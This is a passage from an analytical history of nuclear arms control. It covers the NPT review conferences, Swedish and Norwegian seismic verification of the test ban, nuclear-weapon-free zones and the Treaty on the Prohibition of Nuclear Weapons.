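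### The conferences of 1995 and 2000

The treaty's time limit gave the smaller states one more chance to bargain. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reports that 175 of the 178 members attended the 1995 conference, which Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka chaired. Canada gathered support from more than a hundred countries for extending the treaty indefinitely. South Africa, which had dismantled its own six bombs before joining, proposed that members adopt a set of principles along with the extension.

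The conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers accepted more thorough reviews, a target of completing a test-ban treaty by 1996, and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Countries finished the test-ban treaty that year, though they had been negotiating it since 1994. The conference could not agree on how well the nuclear powers had done so far. The Acronym Institute explains that the nuclear powers wanted approval for their progress, while the non-aligned states wanted to commit them to a programme.

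Ireland, Sweden, Mexico, Brazil, Egypt, New Zealand and South Africa sought such a programme through the New Agenda Coalition. In 1998, *Irish call for abolition of nuclear arms wins decisive UN support*, in The Irish Times, reported on an Irish-led resolution calling on the nuclear powers to make "an unequivocal commitment" to eliminate their arsenals. The United States, Britain and France opposed it. At the 2000 review conference, all five nuclear powers in the treaty accepted very similar wording as one of thirteen practical steps towards disarmament.

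That was a considerable diplomatic success, but it had little lasting effect. The thirteen steps included bringing the test-ban treaty into force, keeping the 1972 treaty limiting missile defence, and finishing talks within five years on a ban on producing bomb material. The test ban is still not in force, the United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002, and negotiators have not produced a ban on bomb material. Because the steps were political promises, no member could take legal action against another for abandoning them.

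### Three failed reviews

The review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed document. In 2015 the United States objected to plans for a conference on the Middle East zone. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied.

The dispute in May 2026 was mainly about Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which had been under safeguards. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had cut passages about North Korea and the Ukrainian power station in the hope of a compromise, but decided not to put the document forward.

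The document would have done little for disarmament even if everyone had accepted it. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, describes how the five nuclear powers removed any commitment to begin negotiations, or even to hold urgent discussions. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals had expired in February. The other members did keep a passage supporting the test-ban treaty, despite strong American opposition.

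The review conference's failure to reach agreement left members' legal obligations unchanged, and earlier conferences, including those of 1990 and 2005, had ended the same way. It is not good evidence that members are about to leave, because the dispute was over Iran and the pace of disarmament, and most countries still supported the treaty. It does show that a majority cannot use the reviews to make the nuclear powers disarm, since every member has to agree. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) contrasts this with 1985, when the United States and the Soviet Union set aside their differences to reach agreement. Both times, the outcome depended heavily on what the strongest members wanted. The next review is in 2031.

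### Whether the treaty reduced proliferation

Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the treaty, and CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has built a bomb while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. But countries that do not want nuclear weapons are the most likely to join. Suppose 100 countries have no interest in a bomb and ten want one. If the 100 join and the ten stay out, no member will try to build a bomb and every non-member will, even if the treaty has no effect.

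The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this selection problem in 2016. They used countries' records of joining other treaties to estimate how willing each was to make such commitments, then compared NPT members with similar non-members. Members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of members and non-members, but the method may not remove the whole problem, because a country can be keen on treaties in general and still want a bomb.

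CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 quantitative studies with varying results and examines whether statistics can measure the treaty's effect. Few countries have ever tried to build a bomb, and almost every country is now a member, which leaves very few non-members for comparison. The treaty may also have made it harder for non-members to buy equipment, in which case comparing them with members would understate its effect. The treaty probably reduced proliferation, because inspections make cheating riskier and membership gives domestic opponents of a bomb an argument against it, but nobody can say by how much.

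### How much the smaller powers changed

The main objection is that the superpowers would have wanted a treaty like this anyway. The United States did not want an ally's bomb to drag it into a nuclear war, and the Soviet Union feared nuclear-armed neighbours, above all West Germany. Both superpowers refused to reopen Articles I and II. They also rejected India's demand for an end to the production of bomb material and Brazil's demand for a right to peaceful nuclear explosions. Non-aligned countries asked for a promise that nuclear powers would not attack them with nuclear weapons, but received a Security Council resolution that added nothing to the UN Charter. The disarmament article has no deadline or means of enforcement.

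This objection is largely right about the rules that bind the superpowers. It is less convincing about the treaty as a whole, because American officials believed they needed the amendments to win enough support. Without the Euratom compromise, West Germany and Italy might well have stayed out, and the Soviet Union would then have had little reason to join. Ireland also deserves some credit for getting governments to discuss the spread of nuclear weapons separately from general disarmament, years before the superpowers settled their differences over NATO.

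The smaller powers did best when the superpowers needed their consent and were willing to make concessions to get it. They had most of this bargaining power before they signed, and some again in 1995, when the treaty's future depended on a majority vote. By making the treaty permanent, they protected a rule most of them valued for their own security, but gave up their best opportunity to demand disarmament in return.

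## The view that technical expertise gives influence: Swedish seismology and the test ban

Sweden dropped its plans for a nuclear weapon in the 1960s, but Swedish scientists later led the group that designed a worldwide system for detecting nuclear tests. On one view, a small state can make itself necessary by knowing how to check an agreement that the great powers do not trust each other to keep. The detection system became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions. The system has worked well, but the treaty is still not in force.

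### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

If an underground test traps its radioactive products, distant observers can detect it only by its seismic waves. Body waves travel through the Earth's interior, and the fastest of them, P waves, arrive first. Surface waves travel more slowly along the outside. Earthquakes produce the same kinds of waves, so seismologists try to tell the two events apart by their depth, the direction of the first ground movement and the relative strength of the body and surface waves.

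No country has tested a nuclear weapon more than about three kilometres underground, while many earthquakes start much deeper, so showing that an event was deep rules out an explosion. Part of each P wave travels up from the source, bounces off the surface and arrives after the direct wave. The delay is roughly twice the depth divided by the wave's speed. At six kilometres a second, a source 30 kilometres down gives a delay of ten seconds. A source one kilometre down gives a delay of a third of a second, so the two arrivals blur together and the event could be either an earthquake or an explosion.

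An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground first moves up at every seismic station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. Checking the direction of the first movement is a simple way to tell the two apart, but it often fails for small events because background noise hides that movement.

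Seismologists also distinguish explosions from earthquakes by comparing two magnitudes, mb for body waves and Ms for surface waves. In an earthquake, a fault can slip over several kilometres for some seconds, which produces strong, long surface waves. An explosion is smaller and briefer, so its Ms is typically about one unit lower than that of an earthquake with the same mb, and each unit represents a tenfold difference in wave size. The comparison is not infallible, as Howe, Ekström and Richards (2020) found in *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* that the depth of burial significantly affects an explosion's surface waves.

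Surface waves from small events disappear in the noise, but Swedish researchers used their absence as evidence. If an earthquake of a given body-wave magnitude (mb) should have produced visible surface waves and none appear, an explosion becomes more likely. *Seismic event identification by negative evidence* extended the method by about half a magnitude for North American events recorded in Sweden.

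### How arrays help

An array is a group of seismometers whose records a computer adds together. A wave reaches each instrument at a slightly different time, so the computer first shifts the records so that the wave lines up. With N instruments, the signal becomes N times larger, while random noise grows only by a factor of √N. An array of 25 instruments therefore improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of up to five, or 0.7 magnitude units. The real gain is smaller if nearby instruments pick up the same noise.

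The delays also show the direction of the source, and the time between the arrival of the fast and slow waves gives its distance, so a single array can roughly locate an event. In *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna describe an early trial with six instruments in an area two kilometres across. The array's location estimates differed by a median of 30 kilometres from those of the whole Nordic network, which were themselves uncertain by 10 to 30 kilometres or more.

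### From magnitude to yield

For hard rock at the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, seismologists relate magnitude to the yield Y, in kilotons, by

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

The formula gives a magnitude of about 4.5 for a one-kiloton test and 5.2 for a ten-kiloton test. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, consider it suitable for geologically stable regions, including much of North America and Eurasia. In Nevada, the hotter, more broken rock absorbs more of the energy, so the formula there is mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y.

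| Yield | Semipalatinsk | Nevada | Semipalatinsk formula, with the blast muffled 70 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 4.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 5 kilotons | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 10 kilotons | 5.2 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

The difference between the sites mattered politically. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their tests to 150 kilotons. A Soviet test of that size would have a magnitude of 6.1, and applying the Nevada formula to that magnitude would give about 470 kilotons. Even analysts who allowed for the geology suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. Norwegian seismologists measured a slower wave that travels through the Earth's crust, and found that one part of the Soviet site produced unusually strong P waves. In 1988 the superpowers measured explosions at each other's sites, and the Norwegian estimate for the explosion at the Soviet site was consistent with the limit.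 Ringdal and his co-authors worked at NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that did this research, so they may overstate its part in ending the dispute, which the on-site measurements also helped to resolve.

Even at the right site, an error of 0.2 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of nearly two. The formula also assumes the explosive is packed tightly into rock.

### Hiding a test in a cavity

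A tightly packed explosion crushes and cracks the surrounding rock, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the hot gas expands before it reaches the wall. If the pressure is then low enough, the wall flexes and springs back without breaking, and much less energy escapes as seismic waves. Seismologists call this decoupling. An American experiment in a salt cavity in 1966 reduced the signal by a factor of about 70, or 1.85 magnitude units.

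The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives the example of a one-kiloton explosion a kilometre down in salt, which needs a cavity about 25 metres in radius to weaken its seismic signal as much as a cavity can. A country would have to remove some 65,000 cubic metres of salt without attracting attention, and then keep radioactive gas from leaking. The required volume rises in proportion to the yield, so the method suits small tests best.

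Muffled tests can resemble mining blasts, but miners usually set off many small charges in sequence. According to Khalturin and colleagues, this typically makes a blast 1.5 to 2 magnitude units weaker than a single packed charge. As a result, far fewer mining blasts appear in seismic records than seismologists had feared.

### The 1958 experts and the partial ban

India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing in 1954. Four years later, scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania met in Geneva to discuss how to monitor such a halt. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes a British proposal for 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers. The experts expected this network to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton blast. Inspectors would have had to investigate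 the rest, which Soviet experts estimated at 20 a year and American experts at 100.

The proposed network was never built. In 1959 American scientists described how a test could be hidden by setting it off in an underground cavity. Pierce Corden, a former American arms control official, recounts that the United States insisted in 1962 on seismic stations and inspections inside the Soviet Union, and that the talks failed. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed instead on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which had no monitoring system of its own. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which were easier to detect than underground ones. Most testing then moved underground, although France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

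### Hagfors and the national arrays

Sweden's defence research institute chose a site for a seismic observatory on uniform granite near Hagfors, in the west of the country. *Digitization and analysis of printed seismograms*, by Hellesen, Persson and Gibbons, dates the observatory to 1969 and describes its three stations, which were laid out in a triangle. *Upgrade of the Swedish auxiliary seismic array AS101 in Hagfors*, by Olsson, Grumer and Ivandic, reports that the observatory became part of the treaty's network and that Sweden replaced its instruments in 2021.

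Britain built seismic arrays at home and in Canada, India and Australia. The Canadian array, at Yellowknife, became one of Canada's main contributions to monitoring. Norway had the best location because its geology carried signals from Soviet tests well. Under a 1968 agreement, the United States paid for an array there that was 110 kilometres across and had 22 clusters of instruments. Norwegians ran it, and either country could share the data openly.

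The Americans cut the array to seven clusters in 1976. NORSAR's scientists used some of the spare instruments to develop a much smaller array for nearby events. The finished version, NORESS, had 25 sites and became a model for stations in other countries. Norway had its own expertise, but that expertise depended heavily on American money, because American agencies paid for most of this work as well. By 1970 the United States had spent about $450 million on research into detecting underground tests, far more than any small country could afford.

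### The Group of Scientific Experts

In 1969 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published a study by seismologists from ten countries. They concluded that a network of 50 to 100 good stations could detect tests of ten kilotons or more anywhere, and most tests above one kiloton. But governments only occasionally sent experts to the disarmament conference in Geneva. After one such meeting in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that only a permanent group of experts could design a working system.

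Sweden proposed the Group of Scientific Experts, and the conference set it up on 22 July 1976. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired the group until his death in 1982. Dahlman succeeded him early in 1983 and led it until its work ended in 1996. Frode Ringdal of NORSAR was its scientific secretary throughout, although Norway was only an observer at the conference when the group began.

The group had a technical task, so its members could keep working while their governments disagreed about whether to ban tests. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) credits it with keeping the idea of a ban alive when it had little political support. The group's first report, in 1978, proposed more than 50 stations linked by the telecommunications network that weather services used. Stations would routinely send only short summaries, such as a wave's arrival time and size, because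 telex lines of the time were too slow for more. They would send full recordings only on request.

The group tried out its ideas in three worldwide tests.

| | 1984 | 1991 | 1995–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | 75 | 60 | 133 by the end |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 by the end |
| Data | Summaries | Summaries and sections of recordings | Continuous recordings from the main stations, others on request |
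| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia | The same three and Canberra | Arlington only |

Peter McGregor of Australia coordinated the 1984 test, which showed that stations needed better equipment and more uniform procedures. Soviet experts became more open after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and the group could then plan to exchange full recordings. Peter Basham of Canada coordinated the 1991 test, in which the four data centres took turns merging their lists of events. This experience convinced the group to use a single centre in future.

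The 1991 software was also inadequate for the next test. Its hardest task was matching signals from different stations to the same event. Older programs guessed a location and searched for signals that fitted. NORSAR's method laid a grid over the Earth and calculated when a wave from each point would reach each station. If enough stations had recorded signals at the right times for one point, the program reported an event there. An American contractor built a worldwide version for the third test.

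Ringdal (1996) reported that finding participants for that test took much longer than expected, and that money and training from individual countries had been essential. The United States paid the most, including about $30 million a year for the Arlington centre.

### The treaty and Australia's move

The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, and the United States and Britain in 1992. Treaty negotiations began in Geneva in 1994. The negotiators chose 50 main seismic stations for the International Monitoring System, most of which had been part of the group's third test. They added 120 auxiliary seismic stations and 151 others, which detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactive material. The Arlington centre's software later went to the treaty organisation's data centre in Vienna.

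The Vienna centre lists events and filters out those that look natural, but member states decide whether an event was a nuclear test. This gives countries with their own seismologists, such as Sweden and Norway, influence that many larger countries lack. Members can also demand an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, but only once the treaty is in force.

The test ban treaty can enter into force only if 44 named countries with nuclear reactors all ratify it. India objected to being one of them and wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament. The Geneva conference worked by consensus, which let India block the text in August 1996. Australia then submitted the same text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority was enough. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to three, with five abstentions, but India could still keep the treaty from entering into force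 by refusing to ratify it.

### North Korea's tests

The monitoring system detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The table applies the Semipalatinsk formula to the magnitudes that the Vienna centre measured.

| Test | Magnitude | Yield by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 kilotons |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.2 kilotons |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 kilotons |
| January 2016 | 4.8 | 3 kilotons |
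| September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 kilotons |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 kilotons |

These yields are rough, and published estimates are often higher, partly because deep burial weakens the signal. Analysts also cannot tell a nuclear explosion from an equally large chemical one by seismic waves alone. In 2006 the station at Yellowknife provided the proof when it detected radioactive xenon about two weeks after the test.

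An older case shows how small tests can go unnoticed. In 1992 a Russian newspaper revealed that the Soviet Union had set off a nuclear explosion of a third of a kiloton beside a Ukrainian coal mine in 1979. NORSAR searched its archive and found that its array had automatically recorded an event at the right time but placed it nearly 500 kilometres from the mine. An analyst had left the event out of the published bulletin because the signal was poor. Today's denser network would probably locate such an event much more accurately.

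### American, Russian and Chinese positions in 2025–2026

*Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that 179 countries had ratified the treaty by September 2026. The United States and China signed in 1996 but have not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

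In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin told Russian officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for testing. Russia blames the United States for the test ban treaty's failure to enter into force. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. China says it supports the treaty and has kept to its own halt in testing since 1996.

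The American accusation against China became more specific in February 2026, when officials alleged a secret test on 22 June 2020 and said China had used decoupling. They pointed to a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan. On the Semipalatinsk formula, which is unreliable for events so small, that could mean about five tons of explosive packed in rock or more than a kiloton in a large cavity. The head of the treaty organisation said the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, and that these data alone could not establish their cause. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to make such tests easier to spot.

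### How much the expertise changed

Better seismology cannot explain why governments negotiated a treaty only after the Cold War ended, because the science was largely ready long before then. The 1969 study had already described a workable network, and the 1978 design contained the main elements of the final one.

The preparation still mattered, because the political opportunity was brief. Negotiators finished in less than three years, with a monitoring system that scientists from rival countries had already tested together. Three years later the US Senate rejected the treaty. If the experts had begun their work only in 1994, the talks might well have lasted too long to succeed.

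Doubts about detecting small or hidden tests contributed to the Senate's decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019) describes significant improvements in monitoring since then, yet the Senate has not approved the treaty. Some senators may have had sincere technical doubts, but others wanted to keep the option of testing, an objection that better seismology could not resolve.

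Sweden and Norway gained and kept a large say in how to verify the ban. Dahlman led the treaty commission's work on verification until 2006, according to the Asan Institute. When the United States reduced its support for NORSAR in the 1990s, Norway's foreign ministry increased its funding from 2.1 million kroner in 1995 to 8.2 million in 1998. That money kept Norwegian experts involved after American priorities changed. But neither country could make the United States, Russia or China ratify the treaty, and until it enters into force, nobody can use it to demand an inspection of the Chinese site.

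## The view that states can act without the nuclear powers: weapon-free zones and the ban treaty

A few states, most of them nuclear-armed, have kept the test-ban treaty out of force for thirty years by not ratifying it. Many governments without nuclear weapons think no state should be able to block them in this way. They believe they can change what is legal and acceptable by writing rules among themselves, and that the nuclear powers can accept those rules later. More than a hundred countries now belong to regional zones that exclude nuclear weapons, and 75 have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), a worldwide ban adopted in 2017.

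### The Treaty of Tlatelolco

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation traces the first regional treaty to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. Latin American countries could have suffered in that war without any say in it. Brazil proposed a nuclear-free Latin America at the United Nations that autumn, and Mexico then took the lead. In 1963 its president, Adolfo López Mateos, persuaded the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile and Ecuador to join him in calling for a treaty. Alfonso García Robles, a Mexican diplomat who later worked on the NPT, chaired the negotiations in Mexico City. The treaty opened for signature on 14 February 1967 and was named after Tlatelolco, the district where Mexico had its foreign ministry.

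Members promise not to test, make or acquire nuclear weapons, and not to let anyone else keep them on their territory. The second promise would have ruled out the Soviet missiles if Cuba had been a member. Members also accept IAEA safeguards and report twice a year that nothing forbidden has happened, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). A small agency in Mexico City supervises the treaty, and the IAEA can make special inspections. One article allows nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes if they comply with the rest of the treaty. Brazil and Argentina took this as permission to develop such explosives, while Mexico thought no existing device could meet the condition.

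The negotiators disagreed about when the treaty should take effect. Brazil wanted to wait until everyone concerned had joined, and the text accordingly lists four conditions:

- every country in the region ratifies the treaty
- outside countries with territories in the region ratify a first protocol
- every nuclear power ratifies a second protocol
- members conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA.

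Any one of these governments could have blocked the treaty for decades. The negotiators therefore let each country waive some or all of the conditions for itself and be bound by the treaty without waiting for the others. Mexico did this in September 1967. On 25 April 1969 Barbados became the eleventh country, which was enough to set up the agency.

Brazil ratified in 1968 but did not waive the conditions until 1994, the year Argentina ratified. In the meantime both countries built enrichment plants outside full international inspection. They ended their nuclear rivalry mainly through agreements with each other around 1990, after their armies had given up power, so the treaty deserves only limited credit. But their neighbours went ahead without them. Cuba, the last of the 33 members, ratified in 2002.

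### What the nuclear powers promised

Under the first protocol, Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of their territories in the region. France was the last to ratify, in 1992. The second protocol commits the nuclear powers to respect the zone and "not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons" against its members. Britain ratified it in 1969, the United States in 1971, France and China in 1974 and the Soviet Union in 1979. Non-aligned countries had asked for a similar promise during the NPT negotiations but did not get one.

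The United States said it would reconsider the promise if a member carried out an attack with a nuclear power's help. It also said that members could still let nuclear-armed ships and aircraft pass through, so its own forces gave up very little.

The Falklands War of 1982 came closest to testing these commitments. Argentina had not ratified the treaty, so Britain's no-use promise did not protect it, but Britain had agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of the islands. In 2003 the Ministry of Defence confirmed that some British warships had carried nuclear depth charges to the South Atlantic, but said that none had entered the islands' territorial waters. The protocol may have influenced where the ships went, but it did not keep the weapons out of the war zone.

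### Four more zones

Other regions copied the idea. The table combines treaty records with the United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties*, which gives the protocols' status as of December 2020. The African figure is from the Atomic Heritage Foundation and is for 2017.

| Zone | Opened for signature | In force | Members | Nuclear powers that had ratified the no-use promise |
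|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean (Tlatelolco) | 1967 | 1969 | 33 | All five |
| South Pacific (Rarotonga) | 1985 | 1986 | 13 | Britain, China, France, Russia |
| Southeast Asia (Bangkok) | 1995 | 1997 | 10 original signatories | None |
| Africa (Pelindaba) | 1996 | 2009 | 41 | Britain, China, France, Russia |
| Central Asia (Semipalatinsk) | 2006 | 2009 | 5 | Britain, China, France, Russia |

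Mongolia, which lies between Russia and China, declared itself a nuclear-free country in 1992 and later won UN recognition. The British disarmament group Article 36 (2014) counted 115 countries in the five zones, or 60% of the UN's members. The United States has signed the protocols for the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia. In 2011 and 2015, President Barack Obama sent them to the Senate, which had not approved any by the end of 2020.

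The nuclear powers accepted weapon-free zones more readily when the zones did not restrict their navies. The South Pacific treaty lets each member decide whether to admit foreign ships and aircraft, so Australia could keep receiving American warships. France, which had been testing bombs in Polynesia since 1966, did not sign the protocols until March 1996, two months after its last test.

The Southeast Asian treaty was more ambitious. It covers its members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, which can extend 200 nautical miles or more from the coast. The protocol would also forbid a nuclear power to fire from inside the zone at a target outside it. The nuclear powers objected to both rules, and pointed out that boundaries in the South China Sea are disputed. Talks resumed in 2011, but Britain, France and Russia wanted to attach reservations, and the Southeast Asian governments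 asked for more time to consider them.

### New Zealand's port ban

New Zealand went further than the South Pacific treaty required. David Lange's Labour Party won the July 1984 election after promising to keep nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships out of the country's ports. New Zealand was then an ally of the United States and Australia under the 1951 ANZUS treaty.

Early in 1985 the United States asked to send the destroyer USS *Buchanan* to New Zealand. The ship ran on ordinary fuel and probably carried no nuclear weapons, but American policy was never to confirm or deny whether any ship carried them. Lange's government could not be sure, so it refused the visit. The United States cancelled joint exercises and cut back the intelligence it shared. In August 1986 it suspended its promise to defend New Zealand. New Zealand's parliament put the ban into law in 1987.

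American officials probably worried less about New Zealand's ports than about other allies copying the ban, and they had some reason to. In 1988 the Danish parliament voted to remind visiting warships that Denmark did not allow nuclear weapons in its ports. The prime minister called an election over the issue, and Denmark then settled on milder wording. No other American ally adopted a ban as strict as New Zealand's.

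New Zealand's losses were real but bearable. The United States did not impose trade sanctions, and Australia continued to cooperate with New Zealand's forces. New Zealand is also a long way from any likely enemy, so it could manage without an American guarantee more easily than West Germany or Norway could have. The ban became so popular that the opposition National Party accepted it in 1990. Military relations with the United States recovered slowly, and in 2016 an American warship visited for the first time in more than thirty years, after the prime minister was satisfied that it met the law's conditions.

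New Zealand therefore kept control of its harbours and eventually recovered much of its relationship with the United States, but it had little effect on American nuclear policy. The US Navy did remove nuclear weapons from its surface ships after 1991, but it did so because the Cold War was ending.

### From the humanitarian conferences to a treaty

The campaign for a worldwide ban grew out of three conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people. Norway hosted the first in Oslo in March 2013, and 127 governments attended. Mexico and Austria hosted the others in 2014, and 158 governments attended the last, in Vienna. Experts told the delegates that no government or aid agency could adequately help the victims of even one nuclear explosion in a city.

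This was a shrewd choice of subject because, while the nuclear powers could claim to know more than anyone else about deterrence, doctors, the Red Cross and survivors of Hiroshima had more authority on burns and radiation sickness. Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons, but there was no equivalent ban on nuclear weapons. After Vienna, Austria invited other countries to pledge to fill this "legal gap".

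Supporters then took the proposal to the UN General Assembly, as Australia had done with the test ban, since a majority was enough there. In December 2016 the Assembly voted to start negotiations, in which none of the nuclear-armed states took part. On 7 July 2017 the negotiating conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, cast the vote against. It had come because its parliament insisted, and it said the text was incompatible with its obligations to the alliance.

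Members of the ban treaty may not develop, test, make, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons, or use or threaten to use them. They also may not help anyone else do these things or allow foreign nuclear weapons on their territory. A NATO country that hosts American bombs could not comply without sending them away, and even a member without such bombs would have trouble taking part in the alliance's nuclear planning.

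A nuclear-armed state can destroy its weapons and then join the ban treaty, or join first and destroy them within ten years, a deadline members set in 2022. The treaty text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies collection leaves members to choose an international authority to verify the destruction. Members can add the details when a nuclear-armed state wants to join, but until then critics can fairly say that the treaty has no working plan for the hardest part of disarmament.

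The treaty came into force on 22 January 2021, ninety days after its fiftieth ratification. By late 2026 it had 75 members, and another 26 countries had signed without ratifying. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) acknowledges that the treaty began to fall behind the NPT, the test ban and the biological and chemical weapons treaties about three and a half years after opening for signature.

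### The 2026 review conference

Members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, under Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, while 46 other non-members came as observers. The conference adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

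The joint declaration from the ban treaty's first review conference rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). It also called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. Consensus was easier to reach than at the NPT reviews because no nuclear-armed state was there to object.

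The most practical decision was to help people harmed by the world's more than 2,000 nuclear tests. The United Nations will run a programme that matches affected communities with governments and organisations willing to pay for help, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Members put off creating an international trust fund, although the United Nations says they had been consulting on one since at least April 2024. The countries that carried out the tests are all outside the treaty, so the money for a fund would have to come from members, many of which are poor, or from voluntary donors.

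Before the conference, Laura Rose Brown warned in *Defining Success at the First Review Conference* (2026) that early reviews set expectations. If members measured success by whether they agreed on a document, the treaty might become known for procedure instead of improving people's lives. The matching programme could meet her standard, but only if donors come forward.

### What the ban changed for its members

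The ban treaty's prohibitions changed little for most members. Nearly all of them had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, and most also belonged to a regional zone. The new obligations were mainly the bans on threatening to use nuclear weapons and on encouraging others to have them.

Help for victims is a more substantial addition, because neither the NPT nor the Treaty of Tlatelolco requires it. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons at Semipalatinsk, and Kiribati, which now includes Christmas Island, where Britain tested hydrogen bombs, have led the work on it. The ban treaty gave these countries a regular forum in which their experience counts for more than military power, though by the end of 2026 it had led to much more discussion than funding.

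Supporters also hope that the ban will discourage investment in companies that make nuclear weapons. In January 2018, six months after the vote, the large Dutch pension fund ABP said it would sell its shares in them. But some investors, including Norway's sovereign wealth fund, had excluded such companies years before the vote. Governments pay for the weapons and can keep the manufacturers profitable whoever owns the shares. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments have also urged investors to put more money into defence. Divestment is therefore better evidence of changing opinion among some investors than of pressure on any weapons programme.

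### Whether the ban harmed the NPT

The United States, Britain and France opposed the ban partly because they feared it would divide NPT members and draw attention away from inspections. The critics' most specific complaint is that the ban requires members to keep the safeguards they already have but not to accept the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stronger inspection agreement. That was a missed opportunity, though it leaves inspections no weaker than before.

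There is little evidence that the ban has done wider harm. No country has left the NPT in favour of it. The 2015 NPT review failed before the ban existed, and the 2022 and 2026 reviews failed over Ukraine and Iran. Flatoff and Kimball quote the president of the 2026 conference calling a third failure "disastrous for this regime", but the delegates had not divided over the ban. Hanson (2026), writing before that conference, put the main responsibility for rescuing the NPT on the nuclear powers, whose failure to disarm had angered other members.

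The humanitarian campaign may have slightly influenced the NPT. Inter Press Service reported that the 2026 draft document was the first at an NPT review to mention the human and environmental effects of nuclear testing. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the ban, credited activists and affected communities for the mention. But the conference never adopted the draft, which said very little about the ban itself.

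### Nuclear-armed states and their allies

Supporters mainly hope that the ban will make nuclear weapons shameful, as the 1997 landmine treaty did with landmines, even among some governments that never joined. Their best evidence is from 2022, when the ban's members condemned all nuclear threats in June and the G20, a group of large economies that includes six nuclear-armed states, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible" in November. The ban's members may have helped to make such language normal, but China and India were alarmed by Russia's threats over Ukraine for their own reasons. Two years later, Russia widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons.

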